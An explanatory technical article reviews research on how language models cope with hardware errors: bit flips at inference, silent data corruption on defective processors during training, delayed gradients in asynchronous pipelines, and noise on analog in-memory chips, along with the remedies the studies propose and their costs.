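Within a block, the model expands each token's list of activations and later shrinks it. In Phi-3.5-mini, the expanding layer turns 3,072 numbers into 16,384. Faults did the least harm in this layer and the most in the shrinking layer of the last block, where they lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8% in Phi-3.5-mini and from 82.1% to 72.1% in a DeepSeek model. According to the paper, expansion dilutes an error among more numbers and shrinking concentrates it. Another possible explanation is that the shrinking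 layer comes last in its block, so in the final block its errors go almost directly into the scores for the next token.

Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A flipped weight in an unused expert does no harm. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that a model of this type tolerated memory faults better than an ordinary model from the same family. Sun and colleagues compared a different pair of models on multiple-choice questions and found the reverse. Both studies identify the small component that chooses the experts as a weak point. When Sun and colleagues damaged its weights, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs.

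### Crashes

Both studies changed only weights and activations, but a language model also depends on program code that calculates each number's memory address. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers that a graphics processor's instructions use, so their faults could also corrupt those addresses. They tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights.

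A single flip caused a crash, a hang or a wrong answer in roughly 15% to 30% of runs, depending on the model. With eight flips, the figure was over 75%. More than 90% of the crashes and hangs came from attempts to use an illegal memory address, which a network can't average out as it may a wrong number. Chai and colleagues add that language models fail more often in such tests than conventional programs do, mainly because they crash more. If so, the opposite of the popular claim is true for this kind of fault.

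Chai and colleagues also found math problems relatively robust, whereas Sun and colleagues found them the most vulnerable. Chai and colleagues' method is very slow, so they used single examples that the model reliably got right. One math problem can't represent a whole test, so the disagreement probably means little.

### From one fault to millions

In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) reported that unprotected language models collapsed at every nonzero bit error rate they tested. Their main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect guessing between. With 1% of bits flipped, perplexity rose from 7.7 to about 3,900 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6.2 to about 380 for Llama-2-13B. On multiple-choice tests, the models they tried did no better than chance.

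This result doesn't contradict the small losses in the other studies, because the lowest flip rate tested in this study was 1%. In a model with seven billion 8-bit weights, that rate means hundreds of millions of flips. About 8% of the weights in an affected layer change, so a weighted sum with 4,096 terms contains about 315 wrong weights, and the argument that one bad term barely affects a large sum no longer applies.

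Even a low rate of bit flips causes many faults at once in a large model. Seven billion 16-bit weights contain 112 billion bits, so flipping one bit in a million causes about 112,000 flips, about 7,000 of them in a top exponent bit. Sun and colleagues' memory faults changed two of the 112 billion bits.

If each fault independently had a 2.28% chance of ruining an answer, 30 faults at once would ruin about half of all answers, and 200 would ruin about 99%. Chai and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with independence. If one flip causes a failure 15% of the time, eight independent flips should cause a failure about 73% of the time.

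Small networks also fail after a few dozen flips. Bacellar and colleagues found that the accuracy of floating-point classifiers with one layer of 256 hidden units fell to chance when about one bit in 100,000 flipped. For 784-pixel images, such a network has about 200,000 weights of 32 bits each, so this rate flips about 65 bits, only two of them top exponent bits.

Wider networks lost more accuracy at the same bit-flip rate. A network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on handwritten digits, while one with 64 units lost little. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to errors that add up across a unit's many inputs. A simpler reason may be that the wider network has 16 times as many bits, and so 16 times as many flips. Extra units may help a network tolerate the loss of a fixed number of units, but at a fixed bit-flip rate they also add faults.

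The realistic fault rate depends on the hardware. Sun and colleagues consider two independent faults during one answer extremely unlikely on the servers they have in mind. Rates of 1% or more are a concern for small devices that run their memory at a reduced voltage to save energy. Sun and colleagues repaired the damaged weight after every run, but on a real server, an undetected flip in a stored weight would affect every later answer until the software reloaded the model.

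### Remedies

Flips that an attacker chooses do far more harm than random ones, and the figures below are for random flips only.

| Remedy | Cost | Coverage | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | An eighth more storage | Any single flip in a 64-bit word | Any stored data |
| Codes embedded in the weights (Rahaman and colleagues) | No extra storage, but less precise weights in some layers | Perplexity unchanged with 6% of bits flipped | Qwen2.5-7B, with flips only in protected layers |
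| Value clipping | A comparison for each value | Only values outside the normal range | Related designs in small classifiers |
| Selective checksums (*Not All Errors Are Equal*) | 31% to 32% of the arithmetic of checking every layer | 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy | Three language models |
| Lookup-table networks (Bacellar and colleagues) | A new network, often slightly less accurate | About 2% of accuracy lost with 10% of bits flipped | Small classifiers |

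When bit flips are rare, ordinary error-correcting memory protects stored weights far better than the network's own tolerance does. Seven billion 16-bit weights fill 1.75 billion 64-bit words of memory. If one bit in a million flipped, the memory would repair nearly all the damaged words. Only four or five words would contain two flips, which the memory would detect but not repair. The software could reload those words from disk. If 1% of bits flipped, about one word in six would contain two or more flips, which the memory could not repair.

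Rahaman and colleagues designed their code for such high rates. It protects only the top four bits of each 8-bit weight, in layers that hold about 40% of the weights. Each group of 12 weights supplies 48 bits, and 88 check bits make it possible to repair up to 12 flips. At a rate of 6%, the 48 bits contain about three flips on average. Storing the check bits separately would make the model more than a third larger, so the method writes them into the low-order bits of weights in other layers, where small changes do little harm.

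The best results depend on those other layers staying free of faults. When some of the check bits were in damaged layers, a 6% error rate lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a broad knowledge test from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues also tried flips throughout a network, but only in a small image classifier. With 12% of bits flipped, the classifier got 89% of pictures right with protection and 11% without it.

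Value clipping replaces any number outside a normal range with the nearest permitted one. If the limit for weights is 1, a weight that jumps from 0.5 to 32,768 becomes 1, an error of only 0.5. Clipping limits the errors from the one bit that causes most of the damage, but it misses a flipped sign. Bacellar and colleagues tested a related idea by training small classifiers whose units have bounded outputs. These tolerated higher error rates than classifiers whose units had no upper limit, but the test doesn't show how well clipping would work in a language model that has already been trained. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, protected the exponent bits and also trained the model to correct errors itself. Under bit flips, the perplexity of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was 36 points better with both methods than with no protection. Because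 they combined the two, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from protecting the exponent.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* applies checksums mainly to the shrinking layers to catch wrong results from the arithmetic units, and leaves the expanding layers unchecked. It measures the overhead in arithmetic operations, so the effect on running time could be different. The check also multiplies by the same stored weights as the model, so it can't detect a weight that was already wrong.

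The same paper proposes computing the first token twice and starting again if the two copies differ. This caught 82% of harmful activation faults in the first two stages and lengthened the wait for the first token by only 3.4%. It missed some faults that occurred while the model was reading the prompt, because both copies then relied on the same damaged record of the prompt. Another proposal, to use 8-bit integers in the shrinking layers, looks less attractive because it lowers accuracy when there is no fault, as in most runs. On the science test, accuracy without faults fell from 85.2% to 84.4%, while accuracy after a fault rose from 81.8% to 83.0%.

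A lookup-table network uses no weights. Each unit takes a few binary inputs, uses them as an address and outputs the bit stored there. With six inputs, the table has 64 entries, so a flipped entry affects the output for only one of 64 input patterns, and can only change it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In Bacellar and colleagues' tests, such networks lost about 8% of their accuracy with 20% of bits flipped and fell to chance only at 50%. Conventional floating-point networks for the same tasks were already at chance with 1% of bits flipped. The tasks were small, such as recognizing digits and spoken keywords, and Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large language model.

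## Training with defective processors and out-of-date gradients

If a bit flips in a finished language model, the software can reload the correct weights from disk. During training, every step changes the weights, so there is no finished copy to reload, and a fault may affect the model permanently. But later steps may also undo the damage, which can't happen once training is over.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the network takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then computes the loss, which is higher when the network gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. A 0.01 increase in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Finally, a rule called the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the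 direction that should lower the loss.

### How later steps correct an error or preserve it

Suppose a model has a single weight x, and its loss is (h/2)x², where h is the curvature. The loss is lowest at x = 0, and its gradient is hx. At each step, the optimizer multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from x. If the step size times h is 0.5, every step halves x, for example from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. If a fault then turns the 1 into a 9, the next steps halve the 9, and after ten steps x is below 0.01. The optimizer corrects the error without having to detect it, because each gradient depends only on the current weight.

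Like training, Newton's method for calculating square roots improves an estimate step by step and recovers from a wrong intermediate value. Some of the fault tolerance of training may therefore come from repeated correction rather than from any likeness to a brain.

Errors can do more harm in real training than in the example. The loss of a large network has many low points, and an error can push the weights toward a different one, which may be as good or worse. Most optimizers also use past gradients, so an error can affect later steps. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose a gradient is usually about 1 and a fault makes it 1,000 for one step. With a common setting, the average square jumps from 1 to about 1,000, and after 1,000 more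 steps it is still about 370. The weight then moves at about a nineteenth of its normal speed. To prevent this, most training software scales all the gradients down if their overall size exceeds a limit, which is called clipping.

### Machines known to be defective

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they returned wrong results without warning. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Because they fixed the order of all operations, healthy machines produced bit-identical results, and any difference had to come from the defective hardware.

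To study single computations, they overwrote the defective machine's results with the correct ones after each block of layers, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong, but the figure was below 0.002% on all except two machines. The errors came in bursts, and some were more than 100 times as large as the correct value.

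Defective processors caused small errors in each update. Ma and colleagues reset the weights to the correct values after every step and compared the gradients. The largest error on any machine was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. On the median machine, the largest error was 0.8%.

When Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate over a whole run, the loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machines' weights. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its weights began to drift about as fast as those on machines with far more errors. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault starts the drift, but that the drift's speed depends mostly on the shape of the loss. Drift alone is weak evidence of harm, since harmless rounding differences can also make the weights of two runs drift apart.

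They also fine-tuned an existing seven-billion-weight model, which means training it further for a particular task. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the model trained on the healthy machine got 90.8% right. Most of the models trained on defective machines scored between 89.8% and 90.8% and disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of questions. Changing the order of the training examples on a healthy machine had a larger effect, altering 6.7% of answers.

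One machine, however, produced a model that got every question wrong, though it produced normal models for other tasks. The loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. On other machines the loss jumped earlier and the models recovered. Another study on real defective hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is and with the region of the loss the weights are passing through.

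These tests were harsher than ordinary large-scale training in that the defective machine did all the work instead of a small share. But the pretraining runs were short and had none of the jumps in loss that sometimes occur in real ones, which made the tests milder in that respect. Checking for errors more often also reduced them. One machine almost never made errors when the experimenters checked every block, but made them at every step when they checked only once per step. The experimenters suggest that the extra checks reduced the load on the processor.

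### Where a fault does most damage

Defective machines are rare, and researchers can't choose where the faults occur. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore flipped bits in matrix products on one healthy processor while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*). Faults in the forward pass caused brief jumps in the loss but hardly affected the final result. Faults in the backward pass did much more harm because they corrupted the gradient directly.

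Faults did much less damage when they occurred less often. Without faults, the 60-million-weight model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. With a particularly harmful fault in the backward pass at every step, the loss was 7.38. It was 4.77 when the fault occurred in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in 100 and 4.30 with one in 1,000. When faults are rare, training has time to recover between them.

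Clipping prevented most of the worst damage. Without it, one corrupted gradient made Adam's running average of squared gradients infinite, and the affected weights stopped changing. But if the gradient's overall size is infinite, the clipping formula multiplies every gradient by zero, and the step discards the whole batch. In a large run, where thousands of processors average their gradients, a single faulty processor could therefore waste the work that all the others did for that step.

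*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the parts of the network more closely. In an attention block, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to give each of those tokens a share, then averages their values according to the shares. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In two models with about 130 million weights, the experimenters corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in one layer, in 1% of training steps.

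Faults in values and feed-forward blocks caused large jumps in the loss, which later steps mostly corrected. Faults in queries and keys caused smaller jumps but the largest differences in the final loss. Attention shares always add up to 100%, so a wrong query or key can't make the average of the values larger than the largest value. But it can direct attention to the wrong tokens, and the optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to fit the wrong mixture. The pattern was the same when faults occurred in only 0.1% of steps, or about one step in the whole run.

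This lasting damage may be quite small. Xia and colleagues counted as lasting damage any difference in final loss greater than the largest difference between fault-free runs, which was less than 0.0005. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the loss varied by about 0.006 even without faults, so they could easily have missed such a small effect. The two studies also agree about the backward pass. When Xia and colleagues corrupted ten numbers at a time throughout a larger model, perplexity rose by 4.04. Protecting only the backward pass reduced the increase to 0.07, so nearly all the harm must have come from faults there.

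### One-off faults and lasting defects

A lasting defect, unlike a one-off fault, can cause errors repeatedly throughout a training run. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 processor and recorded how each one corrupted the results. They then reproduced these patterns of corruption in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with either 124 million or 355 million weights. In each run, one of the 16 processors was defective.

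Depending on the number format, between 57% and 76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free result. Defects that acted in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect, while those that acted in 5% or more sometimes did. Even when a defect acted at every step, the median perplexity in one format was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of those runs ended at about 192 or higher. Bit flips in finished models likewise had a mild effect in the typical case and a very bad one in a few cases.

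Some runs crashed or showed obvious jumps in the loss. Others settled at a higher loss without warning, and in some the loss looked normal while the weights drifted. Models from these last runs did slightly worse on two language tests. Tyagi and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden damage, and they may be right. However, Ma and colleagues show that reordering the training examples can also change a model's answers, so a small difference in test scores needs to be checked against several fault-free runs.

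Tyagi and colleagues also found that defects did more harm if they began early in training. They suggest this is because the weights are less settled then, but an early defect also has more steps in which to act. Errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm, which they attribute partly to averaging over 16 processors. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because it also dilutes the effect of a wrong activation, which alters the gradients of only one processor. Wrong activations may do more harm because they corrupt the gradients of many layers at once.

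Evidence from large commercial runs suggests that lasting defects are the main problem. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, checked its training runs for errors over 35 million processor-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checks found 18 incidents on 13 defective processors, and that every incident recurred on the same hardware. At that rate, a run on 10,000 processors would have an incident about every eight days. Ma and colleagues cite similar rates at other companies. Google estimated one incident every week or two while training Gemini, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption.

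Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Even a lasting defect may cause errors very rarely. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one defective processor, and only one run went wrong.

### What it costs to find the faults

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective processors from ByteDance's machines and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the defects appeared before the processors went into service, and about 40% appeared around a year later, as the circuits aged, so stricter testing of new hardware wouldn't solve the problem.

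Training tolerates errors, which makes these defects harder to find. In one test, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. At first, the loss differed by less than 5% from the loss in an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. In another case, the loss jumped in six of ten runs from the same starting point, but at different steps, which led the engineers to suspect the hardware.

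Some errors stop a run but look like software bugs. For example, one processor miscounted the tokens it should send to different parts of a model, and the program crashed later because two lists had different lengths.

Several of the studies also measured what it costs to detect or repair errors:

| Method | Extra running time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step after a suspicious update (Altenbernd and colleagues) | About 1% | Same loss as without faults |
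| Compute queries and keys twice, with further checks elsewhere (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65% to 6.76% | Perplexity within 0.18 of the fault-free level |
| Check a sample of computations (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% | 18 incidents found and one known miss |
| Compute a checksum after every operation (Zheng and colleagues) | 683.9% | Precise location of the error |

The first three methods require far less computation than running everything three times and taking a vote. Repeating a step is worthwhile because, in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, each undetected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. But they switched the faults off during the repetition, as did Xia and colleagues. A lasting defect could produce the same wrong result again, and comparing the two would not reveal the fault. In practice, engineers would also need to repeat the calculation on another processor and remove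 the defective one.

All these comparisons are simplest if healthy hardware gives exactly the same result each time. Although training can absorb many small errors, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance fixed the order of every operation so that they could find faulty machines. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut the time engineers spent on debugging by 70%.

### When the gradient arrives late

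A gradient can also be correct but out of date. Large models often don't fit on one processor, so engineers use pipeline parallelism, dividing the layers into stages and putting each stage on a different processor. Suppose a batch of text is divided into four pieces and passes through four stages. The first piece reaches the last stage in the fourth time slot and the last piece in the seventh, so each processor works for four slots and is idle for three. Smaller pieces reduce the idle time, but some remains as long as every stage waits for the update before starting the next batch.

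In asynchronous training, the stages don't wait for one another, so the optimizer has already changed the weights by the time a gradient is ready. The gradient therefore belongs to an earlier version of the model. Its staleness is the number of updates made in between.

*PipeMare* (2019) used the example with one weight and a loss of (h/2)x² to study the effect of this delay. Let s be the step size times h. Without delay, each step multiplies x by 1 − s, so x shrinks toward 0 as long as s is below 2. With a delay of one step, the rule becomes

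xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − s xₜ₋₁.

If s = 1.5 and x starts at 1, training without delay gives −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. With the delay and both starting values equal to 1, x becomes −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.625. The old gradient keeps pushing x in the same direction after x has passed 0, and the swings get larger.

To find the exact limit, suppose that x is multiplied by the same number z at every step. The rule then gives z² − z + s = 0, whose two solutions have product s. If s is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √s, so x oscillates. The oscillations shrink if s is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If s is between 0 and 1/4, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and x shrinks without oscillating. A one-step delay therefore halves the limit from 2 to 1.

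For a delay of d steps, the equation is zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + s = 0. At the limit, one solution has size exactly 1, so it can be written as cos θ + i sin θ for some angle θ. Rearranging the equation gives s = zᵈ(1 − z). The right side has size 2 sin(θ/2) and angle dθ + θ/2 − π/2. Because s is a positive number, this angle must be zero or a whole number of turns. The smallest θ for which this is true is π/(2d + 1), so training is stable only if

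s < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1))).

The limit is 2 without delay, 1 for one step, about 0.62 for two steps and about 0.05 for 31 steps. A network's loss is steep in some directions and flat in others, and plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of them. If the step size must be 40 times smaller to keep the steepest direction stable under delay, progress along the flattest ones becomes about 40 times slower. Optimizers such as Adam adjust the step for each weight, so this figure doesn't predict the slowdown in real training.

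### One step late or many

Two studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about how much gradient delay matters. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with ten billion weights on 200 billion tokens, using gradients that were always one step late. Its final loss was 1.911, compared with 1.906 for ordinary training. With a correction called error feedback, the final loss was also 1.906.

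Error feedback uses the fact that each late gradient shows what the previous update should have been. The optimizer applies the late update and then adds the difference between the update it should have made one step earlier and the one it actually made. If uₜ₋₁ is the update from the newest available gradient and uₜ₋₂ the one before, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂.

This in effect extends the recent trend in the updates by one step. In the example with one weight and s = 0.1, training without delay multiplies x by 0.9 at each step. In the long run, the delayed rule multiplies it by about 0.887 and the corrected rule by about 0.901, which is much closer to the original. But the correction makes large steps less stable. In the same example, it lowers the stability limit on s from 1 to about 0.62, because extending the trend when x is swinging back and forth makes the swings worse. The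 correction works best when successive updates are similar.

The choice of optimizer mattered even more. In a model with 360 million weights, a one-step delay raised the loss by 0.278 with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, but only by 0.012 with Muon, a newer optimizer. Error feedback reduced these increases to 0.028 and 0.005. With most optimizers, the delay also did less harm if the running average of gradients covered more past steps, probably because each late gradient then had less influence on the update.

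Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, found much more harm. Dividing the same model into more stages made training up to 5.81 times slower. With 32 stages, even the best existing method they tested needed 4.24 times as many steps as with one stage to reach the same loss.

Their explanation is that Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, which works well if the loss is steep along one weight and flat along another. But the steepest direction often involves many weights, like a narrow valley that runs diagonally across a map. Adam then tends to swing from side to side, and a late gradient may point toward the side the weights have already left. Basis rotation estimates the steep and flat directions and applies Adam along these instead of along the individual weights. This reduced the slowdown at 32 stages from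 4.24 times to 1.27 times. In a model with three billion weights, it needed 81.7% fewer steps than the best existing method. The estimates take extra computation, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps, at 54.3% of the processor time in one comparison.

The studies differ mainly in the length of the delay. Jung and colleagues used a schedule in which each stage updates its weights as soon as a gradient arrives. With 32 stages, the last stage has no delay, but the first is 31 updates behind. Zmushko and colleagues used a schedule that collects the gradients from a whole batch before each update, so every stage is one update behind, however many stages there are. This schedule needs a second copy of the weights and, for 32 stages, a batch split into at least 31 pieces.

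Zmushko and colleagues tested both schedules on a model with 135 million weights. With Muon and error feedback, the schedule with unequal delays matched ordinary training at four stages but raised the loss by more than 0.03 at 16. They conclude that a constant delay is crucial for long pipelines. Their test supports their choice of schedule but doesn't show that the constant delay is what helps, because the schedule with unequal delays also had delays of up to 15 updates and made each update from a smaller batch.

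The two studies agree that the harm from delay depends on the optimizer. Jung and colleagues blame Adam's separate treatment of each weight, and Zmushko and colleagues found that SOAP, an optimizer that also rotates the directions, lost only 0.027 under a one-step delay, about a tenth of what AdamW lost. The larger study shows that a one-step delay is almost harmless with a suitable optimizer, at least up to 200 billion tokens, but it doesn't show the same for a delay of 31 steps.

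### How a late gradient differs from a wrong one

A late gradient is also wrong for the current weights, but its error is limited. In the example with one weight, the error is h times the distance x has moved since the software computed the gradient. It shrinks as the steps get smaller and disappears if x stops moving. A flipped bit, however, can make a gradient enormous even when the weights have almost settled.

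Delay is also predictable. The gradient at every step is out of date by a known number of updates, so engineers can build a correction such as error feedback into the optimizer. They can't correct a fault until they detect it, so methods for defective hardware rely on checks and repeated calculations.

Defective processors and out-of-date gradients both do more harm when training is already close to unstable. Zmushko and colleagues found that larger steps and a shorter warm-up, the early period in which the step size gradually rises, often widened the gap between training with delayed gradients and ordinary training. The study of real defective machines linked the damage from faults to the stability of training.

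The end of training matters more for faults than for delayed gradients. A single jump in the loss near the end ruined one of Ma and colleagues' models, although others recovered from earlier jumps. When Zmushko and colleagues removed the delay for the last part of training, the loss barely improved, so the small remaining gap must have come mostly from earlier steps.

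## Language models on analog chips

A working digital chip computes exactly, apart from rounding. An analog chip represents numbers as physical quantities such as currents, so nearly every result is slightly wrong. If networks tolerate noise well enough, engineers could accept these errors in return for lower energy use. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, note that moving weights between memory and processor can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Analog in-memory computing avoids this movement by doing the multiplication inside the memory that holds the weights.

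### How an array multiplies

An analog array is a grid of memory devices. Each device stores a number as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip turns each activation into a voltage and applies it to one row. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, so each device does one multiplication. The currents in a column flow into a shared wire, where they add up. For example, 0.2 volts across 10 microsiemens gives 2 microamps, 0.3 volts across 20 microsiemens gives 6 microamps, and the wire carries 8 microamps. Each column computes a weighted sum, and all columns work at once. Conductance can't be negative, so many designs store a weight as the difference between two devices' conductances.

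Converters turn the digital activations into voltages and turn the column currents into digital numbers. A layer with 3,072 inputs is too large for an array with 512 rows, so engineers split it across six arrays, and digital circuits add the partial sums.

Noise enters at several points. The chip sets each conductance by writing and checking it repeatedly, but a programming error remains until someone reprograms the device. Conductances also drift over hours and days, and read noise makes each reading slightly different. The converters add rounding errors because they have a limited number of levels, 64 for a 6-bit converter. They also clip any current outside their range. Widening the range reduces clipping but makes the steps between levels coarser.

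Programming error is the main source of noise on a 64-core test chip from IBM. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, simulated it with a formula fitted to measurements of that chip. If a weight is w percent of the largest weight, its error has a standard deviation, also in percent of the largest weight, of

2.11 + 0.245w − 0.00306w² + 0.0000123w³.

For a weight at half the maximum, this is about 8% of the maximum, or a sixth of the weight's own value. For a weight at 5% of the maximum, it is about 3.3% of the maximum, or two-thirds of the weight's own value. Small weights are therefore the least accurate relative to their size.

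### When averaging helps

Suppose a column has 100 inputs of 1 and 100 weights of 0.1, so the correct sum is 10. If each weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, or 20% of the weight, the errors partly cancel when added. The error of the sum has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, or 2% of the correct sum.

This benefit is greatest when the terms have the same sign. With 55 weights of 0.1 and 45 of −0.1, the correct sum is 1, but the noise is still 0.2, or 20%. With 50 of each, the correct sum is 0 and the output is pure noise. If the signs are random, the size of the sum is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1, so averaging does not reduce the relative error.

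The errors must also be independent. If every weight is 0.02 too high, the first sum becomes 12 instead of 10, an error of 20%. More generally, if each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the sum of N errors with standard deviation s is

N s² (1 + (N − 1) r).

With r = 0.1, the noise in the first example rises from 2% to 6.6%, and adding more terms cannot bring it below 6.3%.

However, some shared errors are easy to correct. If drift lowers every conductance by 10%, every sum falls by 10%, and the chip can restore the sums by dividing them by 0.9. Karfakis and Gupta use this kind of correction in their simulations of phase-change memory, a common type of analog memory whose conductance falls over time.

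### Noise-aware training

Büchel and colleagues adapted two existing language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, to analog noise. Each model first generated 20 billion tokens of training text. At every training step, the software added fresh random noise to a copy of the weights and ran the forward pass with inputs and outputs rounded as converters would round them. It then compared the noisy model's next-token probabilities with the original model's and updated the stored, noise-free weights to reduce the difference. Finally, it clipped unusually large weights.

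Adding noise steers training toward weights that can change without much effect on the loss. If the loss near its lowest point is (h/2)x², noise in x with standard deviation s raises the average loss by hs²/2. With s = 0.1, the increase is 0.5 where the curvature h is 100, but only 0.005 at a flatter minimum where h is 1.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers under simulated noise from the IBM chip. The retrained models also had 8-bit converters, which the unchanged models didn't, so the comparison slightly understates the gain from retraining.

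| Model and test | No noise, unchanged | Noise, unchanged | Noise, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average of nine tests | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, school math | 79.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average of nine tests | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school math | 45.8 | 22.6 | 30.8 |

Retraining recovered about half of the average loss, but it lowered Phi-3-mini's score on ideal hardware from 70.0% to 68.4%. The training took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors.

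Most of the improvement came from clipping the weights. In a shorter training run, clipping without added noise raised Phi-3-mini's average under chip noise by 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by only another 0.5. Clipping helps because the largest weight sets the scale for the others. If the largest weight is 1 and a typical one is 0.05, the formula above gives the typical weight an error of about 65% of its own value. Clipping the largest weight to 0.25 moves the typical weight up to 20% of the range and reduces its error to about 29%. The clipped model is more accurate on the chip largely because its weights have less noise, and only partly because it tolerates a given amount of noise better.

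Training with noise can help much more when the noise is strong. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) tested a small image network on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. As they raised the noise setting from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 86% to 64%, 10% and 2%. Networks trained with the same noise scored 85%, 79%, 72% and 59%, so training with noise slightly lowered accuracy at the lowest setting.

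Yao and colleagues also found that noise changed the attention shares most in the last four of the network's 12 blocks. When they trained the network to keep its attention shares close to those of a noise-free copy, accuracy at the highest setting rose from 59% to 66%.

### Changing the model without retraining it

Karfakis and Gupta instead rotated the weights in each layer so that the array would compute more accurately. Suppose four columns should produce 8, 0, 0 and 0. The converters then need a range that reaches 8. Rotating the weights suitably changes the outputs to four values of size 4, which need only half the range, so the converters can use finer steps. Digital circuits then reverse the rotation to recover 8, 0, 0 and 0. Rotations also make the largest weights smaller, which has the same benefit as clipping but doesn't change the layer's exact function.

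Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% accuracy on four multiple-choice tests in simulations with 6-bit output converters, one day after programming. Guessing would give about 25%. With the rotations and some smaller changes, it scored 72.2%. Phi-4 has 14 billion weights, while earlier analog studies of language models used one to three billion, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). Smaller models recovered less. For example, Llama-3.2-1B scored 50.1% digitally, 24.6% on a simulated array with 4-bit converters and 41.0% with the method.

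Karfakis and Gupta also reproduced Büchel and colleagues' conditions as closely as they could. On four tests, the unchanged Phi-3-mini scored 72.9%, their rotated version 78.4% and Büchel and colleagues' retrained model 79.7%, compared with about 82% on digital hardware. Rotations gave most of the improvement that retraining did, with far less computation.

The unchanged Phi-3-mini kept most of its accuracy under these conditions, but with 4-bit converters and a day of drift it scored 25.7%, no better than guessing. Its tolerance of analog noise therefore depends heavily on the chip.

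### When the real noise is different

A manufacturer can't retrain a model for every chip, so noise-aware training is useful only if it also works for noise unlike that used in training. Büchel and colleagues' main result tests this. They trained Phi-3-mini with the same amount of noise on every weight in a column, 2% of the column's largest weight, but the simulated chip noise depended on the weight and was always larger than 2%. Training with noise closer to the chip's did not improve the results further.

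They also compared their noise-trained model with one trained only to tolerate rounding to 4-bit weights. Under normal chip noise, the noise-trained model was 5.6 points ahead on average. Its lead grew to 20.6 points when they doubled the noise, and was 7 points under noise modeled on resistive memory, a different type of device.

Models that tolerated rounding, by contrast, didn't always tolerate noise. SpinQuant, a method that prepares a model for 4-bit weights without retraining, kept Phi-3-mini's average at 67.6% on digital hardware. With chip noise, the average fell to 43.7%, below the unchanged model's 62.0%. Rounding to 4-bit integers helps protect a model against bit flips, but it can therefore make the model more vulnerable to analog noise.

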